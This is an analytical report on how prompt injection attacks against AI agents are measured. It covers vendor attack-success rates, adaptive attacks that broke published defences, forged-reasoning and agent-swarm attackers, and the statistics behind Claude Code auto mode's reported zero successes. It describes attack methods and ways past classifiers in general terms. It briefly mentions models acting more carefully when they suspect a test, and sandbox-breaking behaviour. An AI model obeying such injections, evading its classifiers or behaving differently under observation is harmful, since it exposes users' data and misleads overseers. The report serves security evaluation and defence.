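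A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest 15-attempt rate, at 16.5%. The rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller Luna.

Successes cluster here too. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have been 38%, but the measured rate was about half that.

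Clustering also affects how large one model's lead over another appears. On one attempt, Sol was roughly 15 times as likely to fail as Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, it was 10 times as likely. Both ratios are correct, so a vendor could report whichever made its model look better. Anthropic reported the less flattering one, that Sol is "10 times as likely" to fail.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic discloses. Anthropic tested Claude models without extra safeguards but tested rivals through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would favour the rivals, so they probably do not explain Claude's lead. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets in the original competition, so some of the attacks were designed to beat it, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable.

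OpenAI's own tests with Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks instead of 1,130, which may be why its figure for Sol was seven percentage points higher than Anthropic's.

### Why the rates can't be combined

The next table sets out the four results for Opus 5, all with extended thinking and without safeguards.

| Test | Scenarios | Attacker | Attempt-level rate | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
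| Coding | 40 | Shade, trained on earlier models | 0.56% | 13 scenarios broken within 200 attempts each |
| Computer use | 14 | Shade, trained directly on the test cases | 0.54% | 1 scenario broken within 200 attempts |
| Browser use | 129 | Professional testers | 3.70% | 11 scenarios broken within 10 attempts each |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 | Attacks selected from a public competition | 0.2% | 2.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts |

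A single average of these rates would not describe anything a customer would encounter. The plain average of the coding, computer-use and browser rates is 1.6%. Pooling all 12,090 attempts gives 0.9%, because Anthropic made about two thirds of them in the coding test. A company that uses Claude only in the browser has no reason to care about the coding results, but both averages include them.

Attack success rates vary too much between types of work for an average to be a safe guide. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% of the time in the browser, so choosing it for a browser agent because of its coding result would have been a serious mistake. Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four models in the browser, at 0.93%, but it was less robust than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 when operating a desktop. According to Pogorelec, most of the remaining weakness of Claude Haiku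 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark is also in graphical computer use, so its overall score understates the risk for that kind of work and overstates it for the rest.

Even a setting that looks harmless can raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on where the model is used. Extended thinking cut the rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

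Safeguards can change an attack success rate while the model stays the same. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's rate in the browser fell from 0.5% in VentureBeat's comparison to 0.08% in the Opus 5 card two months later. Its rate without safeguards didn't change, so the improvement presumably came from the software around the model.

Testers must also decide what counts as a success. Suppose our mail assistant reads the stranger's email, searches the mailbox for bank statements, and then stops and warns the user. A tester who asks whether the model followed any planted instruction will record a successful attack, while one who asks whether private data left the system will record a failed one. Both results are useful, but only the second test measures how often data is stolen. The Gray Swan figure doesn't measure data theft alone, because it also counts destroyed files and unwanted payments.

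The rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In the browser test it published in November 2025, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, so it excluded attempts where the agent never opened the page with the planted text. Including them would have lowered the reported rate without the model being any harder to trick. That test also used an automated attacker instead of professional testers, so Opus 4.5's 8.0% there and Opus 5's 3.70% in July don't show that Opus 5 is about twice as hard to trick.

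The choice of scenarios may affect an attack success rate more than anything else. If Anthropic had added 40 coding scenarios that nobody could break, both of Opus 5's rates would have halved, to 0.28% and about 16%, without the model becoming any harder to trick. Nothing suggests that Anthropic padded its tests, and choosing browser environments where the model always sees the attack makes that test harder. But nobody has a complete list of what customers do with agents from which to draw a fair sample, so every published rate depends on someone's judgement about which scenarios to include.

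Together, these differences make vendors' results hard to compare, and the vendors' progress has made the problem worse. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of its automated attacker, reports that OpenAI's latest models score close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic says the same about most public benchmarks, so each company builds its own harder tests. Each learns more about its own models that way, but outsiders can no longer compare its results with a rival's.

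### Newer models

Anthropic has released several models since Opus 5, including Opus 5.5 in September. It found that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test. If the tests stayed the same, attack success rates for Opus 5.5 should be roughly the same as those for Opus 5, or lower.

Anthropic did change the design for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model and came out the same month. When certain classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 can answer instead, and Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests. The results are closer to what users will experience, but they are for two models and classifiers combined, so a reader can't compare them directly with the results for Opus 5 alone. Opus 4.8 is also much easier to trick, so the fallback could allow some attacks to succeed that Fable 5.1 would have resisted.

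The successors to those models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate will be too low, and more attempts in the same test won't correct the error.

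## Why do defences that pass their tests fail against new attacks?

A defence may pass a test with an attack success rate of zero because it stops every attack, or because the test did not include the attacks that would have worked.

Suppose the developer of our mail assistant tests it with 1,000 malicious emails from earlier incidents. Let s(a) be the chance that email a makes the assistant leak the bank statements. The test estimates the average of s(a) over emails like those 1,000. A guarantee requires the maximum of s(a), over every email anyone could write, to be zero. If one unusual wording works every time but nobody included it in the test, the measured average can be 0 while the maximum is 1. Testing another 10,000 emails of the familiar kind would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it wouldn't reveal the unusual wording.

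Testers can't try every possible email, and they can't yet rely on mathematical proof instead. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. Testers therefore have to search for the worst attack, and as with OpenAI's automated attacker, the search may find nothing simply because it was poor.

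The 1,000 emails are a static test, because they stay the same whatever the assistant does. An adaptive attacker would revise them after seeing how the assistant responds.

Transferred attacks, like those in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, can make a strong model look more secure than it is, because their developers aimed them at other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and broke all of them at least occasionally. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred to others 44–81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A strong model will therefore tend to do well against attacks developed against weaker models, whether or not it could withstand attacks developed against itself. *Beam Model Technical Report*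 (2026) similarly urges caution in comparing models on its own results, because Gray Swan had trained the test's attacker against Claude models.

Leaving out a type of attack can only flatter a model. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, express this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model survives a determined attacker who uses only techniques of class c. If C contains all the classes and S the ones that the tester tried, then:

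min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

A tester does as well as a real attacker only if the test happens to include the class of attack the model resists least. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could try anything, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique. The restricted attacker presumably did better because it explored that technique more thoroughly. So even an adaptive test can miss a model's worst weakness.

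### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Their attackers all worked in a loop, proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the most promising ones to write the next batch. One version used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help. Another trained an attacking LLM by reinforcement learning, and a third had an LLM repeatedly rewrite the best earlier attempts. The last relied on more than 500 people who entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

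Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on 80 situations from the AgentDojo benchmark and gave the rewriting attacker up to 800 tries in each. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
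| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

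The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A vendor who had run only that test could have reported a perfect score for a model that the adaptive attacker beat in three quarters of the situations. In the situations the adaptive attacker won, the median number of tries before its first success was only 13 to 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

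The other five defences did no better:

- RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and the attackers beat them 98% and 100% of the time.
- StruQ trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. It failed in every case, although the attacker's goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase.
- MetaSecAlign, a model with similar training, went from a reported 2% on the static benchmark to 96%.
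- Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. The attackers evaded it and still got the main model to do a different task, with over 80% accuracy.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that defences such as Spotlighting add no robustness. They believe that a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. With PIGuard switched on, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of legitimate tasks, down from 74%.

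The human contestants did better than the automated attacker. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. But the human result pools the efforts of hundreds of people. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75% of them, and most single submissions failed.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

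Nasr and colleagues advise developers to attack their own defences as hard as they can, tell outside testers exactly how the defences work, and make it easy for people to try breaking them. Developers should not rely on another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because attackers can fool that model too. Surviving all this is necessary but doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

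They left out designs that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted content, because most of the attacks in these scenarios would have been bound to fail against them. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model's judgement, not against every defence.

### What Google learned from training Gemini

Google DeepMind had run into the same problem with its own model. Shi and colleagues wrote the white paper behind Google's announcement that it had made Gemini 2.5 much harder to attack, and the paper contains the figures that the announcement lacked.

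The team tested whether a planted email or calendar invitation could make Gemini send out private information from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker could practise on invented conversations but then had to choose one text, which the testers tried on conversations the attacker had never seen. In every setting, at least one of three automated methods produced a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of these conversations. A highly successful text could cost less than $10 to produce.

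For Gemini 2.5, Google generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with correct responses and trained the model on the pairs. When the team replayed a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 18%, down from 92%. The team then let the attackers adapt to the new model. One method, which writes its attacks in ordinary language, succeeded 94.6% of the time with calendar invitations and 53.6% with emails. The team says that without this second round it would have "incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was.

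The training did reduce the attack success rate for emails, from 99.8% to 53.6%. With calendar invitations, the success rate of a method that adds strings of random tokens to the attack fell from 98.6% to zero. Google had kept the calendar tool out of the training, so some of what the model learned carried over to an unfamiliar tool. But it helped much less against attacks written in ordinary language, whose success rate with calendar invitations fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

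Combining defences worked better still. When the team added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, the figure fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

Adaptive attacks, which are developed against the defended model, aren't always stronger than attacks developed against the undefended one. Shi and colleagues at Google tried three attack methods against eight defences, and the adaptive attacks did worse in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences give the attacker's search poor feedback without making the model any safer. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack.

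### Judging a speaker by style

Ye and colleagues suggest why training may fail to stop new attacks. They distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It may recognise that the text came from a web page and so ignore any commands in it, however the attacker words them. Or it may recognise that the command resembles attacks from its training. The second way fails when an attack looks unfamiliar.

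To find out which of the two a model relies on, the researchers put text imitating the model's own reasoning into a user's message, where the model should treat it as someone else's. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering and then act on its conclusions. The researchers tested six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests that the models almost always refused without the forged reasoning. With it, the requests succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the models and 17–52% of the time against the GPT-5 family. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

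The researchers then had another LLM rephrase each forgery, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Because the argument and its label stayed the same, the style must have accounted for most of the attacks' success.

That experiment used jailbreaks, but the researchers also attacked an agent that was summarising a web page and had access to a file of secrets. Ordinary injections stole the file at most 2% of the time, except against one small model, while forged reasoning succeeded 56–70% of the time. The researchers also used a model's internal states to measure how strongly it treated a planted command as coming from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to steal the file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this measure was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

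If models detect attacks mainly by their resemblance to earlier ones, training on more attacks will still leave gaps. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers added attacks built on only two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to spot injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user pastes. This may be why Anthropic's guide to Opus 5.5 warns about pasted text.

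Training can also make a model too suspicious. A mail assistant that has learned to distrust any request to send bank statements may refuse when its user asks it to send them to an accountant.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorisation. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but they measured internal states in only four models, all much smaller than the leading ones. Gemini improved even with a tool left out of its training, which suggests that models can learn something more general than a list of known attacks, even if they don't reliably learn who is speaking.

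### Newer models, stronger attackers

Vendors have trained their models heavily since those experiments. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks transferred from Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

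Researchers built an attacker out of teams of LLM agents. Each agent writes candidate injections, sees how the target responds and shares notes with the rest of its team, and every agent can look up the best attempts so far. The researchers tested the attacker in 100 invented scenarios, on four versions of Gemini and several models that anyone can download. It reliably tricked models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Every target became much easier to trick when the attacker used a more capable model. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resisted the attacks remarkably poorly given how well they do on tests of ability.

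In these scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs while the agent was booking a tutor. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that logs the vital signs might still refuse to send bank statements to a stranger, so the results don't show how often data theft would succeed. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google puts around Gemini. But they point out that an attacker may be able to combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result.

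A model's score thus depends partly on the attacker used to test it. AutoPI, an attacker built by Damianakis and Psounis, tries 132 ways of constructing an injection and refines the ones that fail. Its success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 was 20–50% higher than those of other recent adaptive attackers. Testing Haiku with only those other attackers would have made it look more robust than it is.

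### Do real attackers have these advantages?

Vendors reply that test attackers have advantages that criminals lack. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic calls the conditions in its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, and they accept that theirs are too. The attacker in their tests knows what the user has asked for, sees everything the agent does and can try again after each failure. A criminal rarely knows how a company has set up its assistant, and each failed email gives someone another chance to notice the attack. The success rates from such tests are therefore poor estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

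The argument is right about the rates, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A criminal can subscribe to the same product, practise on their own account and send the victim only the finished email. In Google's test of Gemini 2.5, the attacker likewise had to commit to one text without seeing the victim's conversation, and still succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. Keeping a defence secret may not help much either. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time with an attacker that knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. Practice helps the attacker less when the victim's company has added its own filters or monitors its mail, but neither experiment measured that.

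Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge is better evidence for the vendors, because real outsiders attacked a working assistant and failed to extract a secret with about 6,000 emails. Willison reports that about 2,000 people took part and sent so many emails that Google suspended the account. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with standing instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. A weak model would probably have leaked the secret.

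But 2,000 people sent the 6,000 emails, an average of three each. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker typically needed dozens of tries against GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model, so most participants probably gave up before they had learned much. Zero successes in a random sample of 6,000 attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000. These emails weren't a random sample, so even that limit doesn't hold for attackers in general.

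The challenge also covered only one assistant with one secret and one set of instructions. Opus 4.6 was far easier to trick in Anthropic's own tests when it operated a graphical desktop without safeguards. The result is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4.6 in other products, or about an assistant that has to act on requests in the emails it receives.

### Is prevention impossible?

If every defence so far has failed against some attack, perhaps every possible defence must. Schneier wrote in July 2026 that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but added that vendors were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The first reader to comment objected that the paper he linked to was about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Several theorems bear on the question, but none proves exactly what Schneier wrote.

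*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a simplified mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. This supports the suspicion that training a model to show a behaviour only rarely doesn't make the model safe. But the paper considers users who persuade a model to break its rules. An attacker who controls only one email in a longer sequence has less influence over the text, and the theorem doesn't show that this is enough to trigger the behaviour.

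*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) deals with filters that inspect prompts for harmful requests. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a minimum amount of computing time to solve. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that a slow, powerful model can solve but a much faster filter can't. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, and it shows only that some models can't be protected by a much faster filter. Its example is a specially constructed model. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, and it too concerns jailbreaks.

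*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfectly preventing prompt injection is impossible in a model that represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. Part of the argument is that finite training can't guarantee how a model will respond to the infinitely many ways of phrasing the same thing.

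This comes closest to Schneier's claim and fits today's LLMs, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the model has no enforced separation. It therefore doesn't rule out a future model that has one, and the paper's conclusion calls for such a model. The theorem also doesn't cover a rule outside the model that blocks the outgoing email. Training can't certify a model's behaviour, but that doesn't mean the model will misbehave.

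Schneier's statement is a sensible working assumption about current models, but "we know" is too strong. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) found some support for it in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. They devised a formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and every model they tested did poorly. But those models are now old, and their poor results don't show that no model could do well.

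Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be vulnerable to some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt an agent's actions without containing any instructions. If a stranger writes in an email that the user's accountant has a new address, our mail assistant might believe it. The next time the user asks it to send the accountant the bank statements, it would follow that request and send them to the stranger.

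## What did zero successes in 720 attempts show about Claude Code?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before most of these actions. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, classifiers replace most of the permission prompts.

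To support the change, Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude Code in auto mode had succeeded. That is the best possible result for a test of that size, and Anthropic disclosed enough about the test for outsiders to work out how much it proves.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains that auto mode uses probes to check incoming content and a classifier to check outgoing actions. If a probe detects what looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it adds a warning to treat the text as suspect.

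The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. If our mail assistant worked this way, the classifier would receive the request to summarise the mail and the attempt to send bank statements to a stranger, but not the stranger's email. The attacker therefore can't present arguments to the classifier directly, and neither can an agent the attacker has fooled.

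Claude Code automatically approves most edits to files in the user's working directory without sending them to the classifier, according to *Choose a permission mode* in Anthropic's product documentation. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the early auto mode, found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of such edits. The test used tasks with ambiguous permissions rather than prompt injections.

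Anthropic also had to decide how strict the classifier should be. In March, a fast filter missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed attempts to 5.7%.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned the August test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as the loss of sensitive data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have tuned its models or classifiers to them.

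Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks on OpenAI's Codex, with and without its Auto-review mode.

| Agent | Models | Success rate, no added protection | Success rate, automatic review on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Trajectory Labs transferred these attacks from Claude Opus 4.7, the older model it had optimised them against. Opus 4.7 is missing from the results, so readers can't see how well the attacks worked on their original target. They were clearly not weak, since nearly a fifth succeeded against an unprotected Sol. But Anthropic had most reason to fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors, so attacks that exploit them may be unusually ineffective against newer Claude models.

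The comparison with Codex has other limits. Both agents browsed the web through Trajectory Labs' software, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model rather than of all the protections a deployment might have. Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the 5.83% figure.

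### How much a zero rules out

A perfect score doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. By the earlier formula, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all 720 fail with probability:

(1 − p)^720

If p is 0.1%, this comes to 49%, so a zero would be unsurprising. If p is 1%, it comes to less than one in a thousand. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which a zero would occur only 5% of the time:

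(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.42%

This is the 95% upper bound. A quick way to approximate it is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

The calculation treats all 720 attempts as independent, but every group of ten shared a scenario, and successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios. At the extreme, all ten attempts in a scenario succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 72 independent results, and the bound is ten times as high:

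(1 − p)^72 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.1%

On this reading, one scenario in 25 could be vulnerable and the test might still have found none of them. The right figure probably lies between the two bounds, because a model's output varies from run to run, so repeating an attack adds some information. Testing three models brought the total to 2,160 attempts but added no new scenarios.

Both bounds also assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks a customer will face, so they don't apply to other kinds of attack. In the coding test described earlier, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded in four of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with the probes on. That is 10%, more than double the higher bound. That test didn't include the classifier for actions, so its result doesn't contradict the zero successes in 720 attempts, but it shows how much results can change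 with a different attacker and different scenarios.

### What auto mode contributed

Without auto mode, attacks on the three Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, a model without extra protection would have about an even chance of resisting all 720 attempts. If auto mode had no effect, both successes would still occur in the unprotected runs about one time in four.

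The test therefore shows very little about what auto mode adds, although Anthropic presented it under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk". The zero is mostly due to the models. The same test is much better evidence for OpenAI's safeguard, Auto-review, because enough attacks on Sol succeeded without it for its effect to show. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 70%.

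Anthropic's browser test in Opus 5's system card is stronger evidence for auto mode. The drop from 3.70% to zero is far too large to be due to chance, though this test also used a fixed set of attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked which ones the classifier caught. The attacks covered data theft, other threats to safety and a broad range of failures. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

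The 7% figure is based partly on attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. On unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version missed nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks, as Anthropic argues.

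Apollo's 7% and Trajectory Labs' zero are compatible because they measure different things. In Trajectory Labs' test, an attack had to fool the model before the classifier mattered, and hardly any did. Apollo's test measured how often the classifier misses a dangerous action once the agent attempts it. If an attacker found an injection that fooled the model every time, the classifier would be the main remaining protection, and Apollo's 7% would be a better guide to the risk than Trajectory Labs' zero.

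A fooled agent may also get more than one try. When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for another way, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the miss rate were 7% and the tries were independent, at least one of three would get through about 20% of the time. Real tries would probably be similar, which would lower that figure. Anthropic also cautions that Apollo built its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

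### "Defeating the lethal trifecta"

Anthropic's announcement says that auto mode relies on classification and therefore "does not eliminate risk", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". For users who need "a hard guarantee" that the agent will respect a boundary, it recommends adding a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode.

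Two members of Anthropic's staff went further, as Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after the announcement. Cat Wu told him at a conference in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the results came out, Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Wu's remark is easier to defend than it looks, because mitigating an attack usually means making it less likely or less harmful. She also said the risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer, a comparison Anthropic supports with a separate study of 1,053 paid testers. But many listeners will have taken her to mean that the attacks no longer work, which neither Trajectory Labs nor Apollo showed.

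Shihipar's phrase is harder to justify, even as a joke. Claude Code in auto mode can still read private files, take in untrusted content and contact outside servers, so all three conditions of the trifecta remain. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data theft, but the classifier doesn't always recognise it, so private data can still get out.

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, and wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. But he wanted "more independent confirmation" and doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package that looked like a routine part of a project. His request for confirmation was reasonable because, although Trajectory Labs is an outside company, Anthropic commissioned its test and chose which results to announce.

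### Does it matter whether it was prompt injection?

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he had got Claude Code to execute an attacker's code in auto mode in a small number of trials (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

Although a few trials can't give a reliable success rate, they can show that an attack is possible. Zero successes in 720 attempts at other kinds of attack is not evidence against that.

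A reader on the discussion site Lobsters objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. Willison agreed and added a correction to his post. Anthropic's test, run by Trajectory Labs, measured prompt injection, so a different kind of attack doesn't show that the result was wrong.

The distinction makes almost no difference to the user. An attacker who can run code on a computer may be able to read the user's files and send them elsewhere, whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction or made some other mistake. A claim about prompt injection covers one cause of data theft, but the user needs protection from theft whatever its cause. Isolation can provide that for some data. Anthropic observes in an engineering post that credentials can't leak from a restricted environment if they never enter it, regardless of why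 the agent misbehaves.

The objection also doesn't apply to every reported attack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes code execution through prompt injection in the strict sense. It reports that the attack worked in auto mode and on models including Sonnet 5, one of the three that Trajectory Labs tested.

Anthropic reportedly closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network traffic. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* notes that this response is known from Rehberger's own account, but it fits Anthropic's documentation, which calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

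That position is sound, but Anthropic's advice to users has become less cautious. Techzine's *Claude Code gets auto mode to reduce interruptions* reported that the company still recommended isolated environments when auto mode launched in March. By September, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as requiring no isolation and described a sandbox or container as additional protection. A user who accepts the default settings may therefore never set up the isolation that Anthropic reportedly regards as the real boundary.

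### The extension to other Claude apps

In a note added to its August announcement on 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would start to become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before it became the default for their organisations. According to Anthropic, a later version of Claude Code also made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions beyond the plans that already had it.

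The October note says that the data in the announcement is specifically for Claude Code. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, which may well have made the other apps safer, but a zero measured in a coding agent can't be applied to an app with different tools and tasks. The browser test in Opus 5's system card covered one of those apps, Claude Cowork. No attack succeeded in any of its 129 scenarios, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which similar attacks would succeed.

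## Is a low failure rate good enough?

People rely every day on protections that sometimes fail. Banks lose money to fraud, spam filters let some spam through, and employees give their passwords to callers who claim to be from IT. Most people judge these protections by whether the losses are tolerable and whether the alternative, such as banks no longer issuing cards, would be worse. If LLM agents should be judged the same way, a low attack success rate may be all a customer needs.

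### The agent as a gullible employee

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the security trade's term for manipulating people instead of breaking into machines. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the attacks that work best in practice increasingly resemble social engineering. One example, a 2025 email that posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

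OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and the worker's employer expects some of them to succeed, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the same job would work under, and to apply them to the agent. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but concedes that using such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

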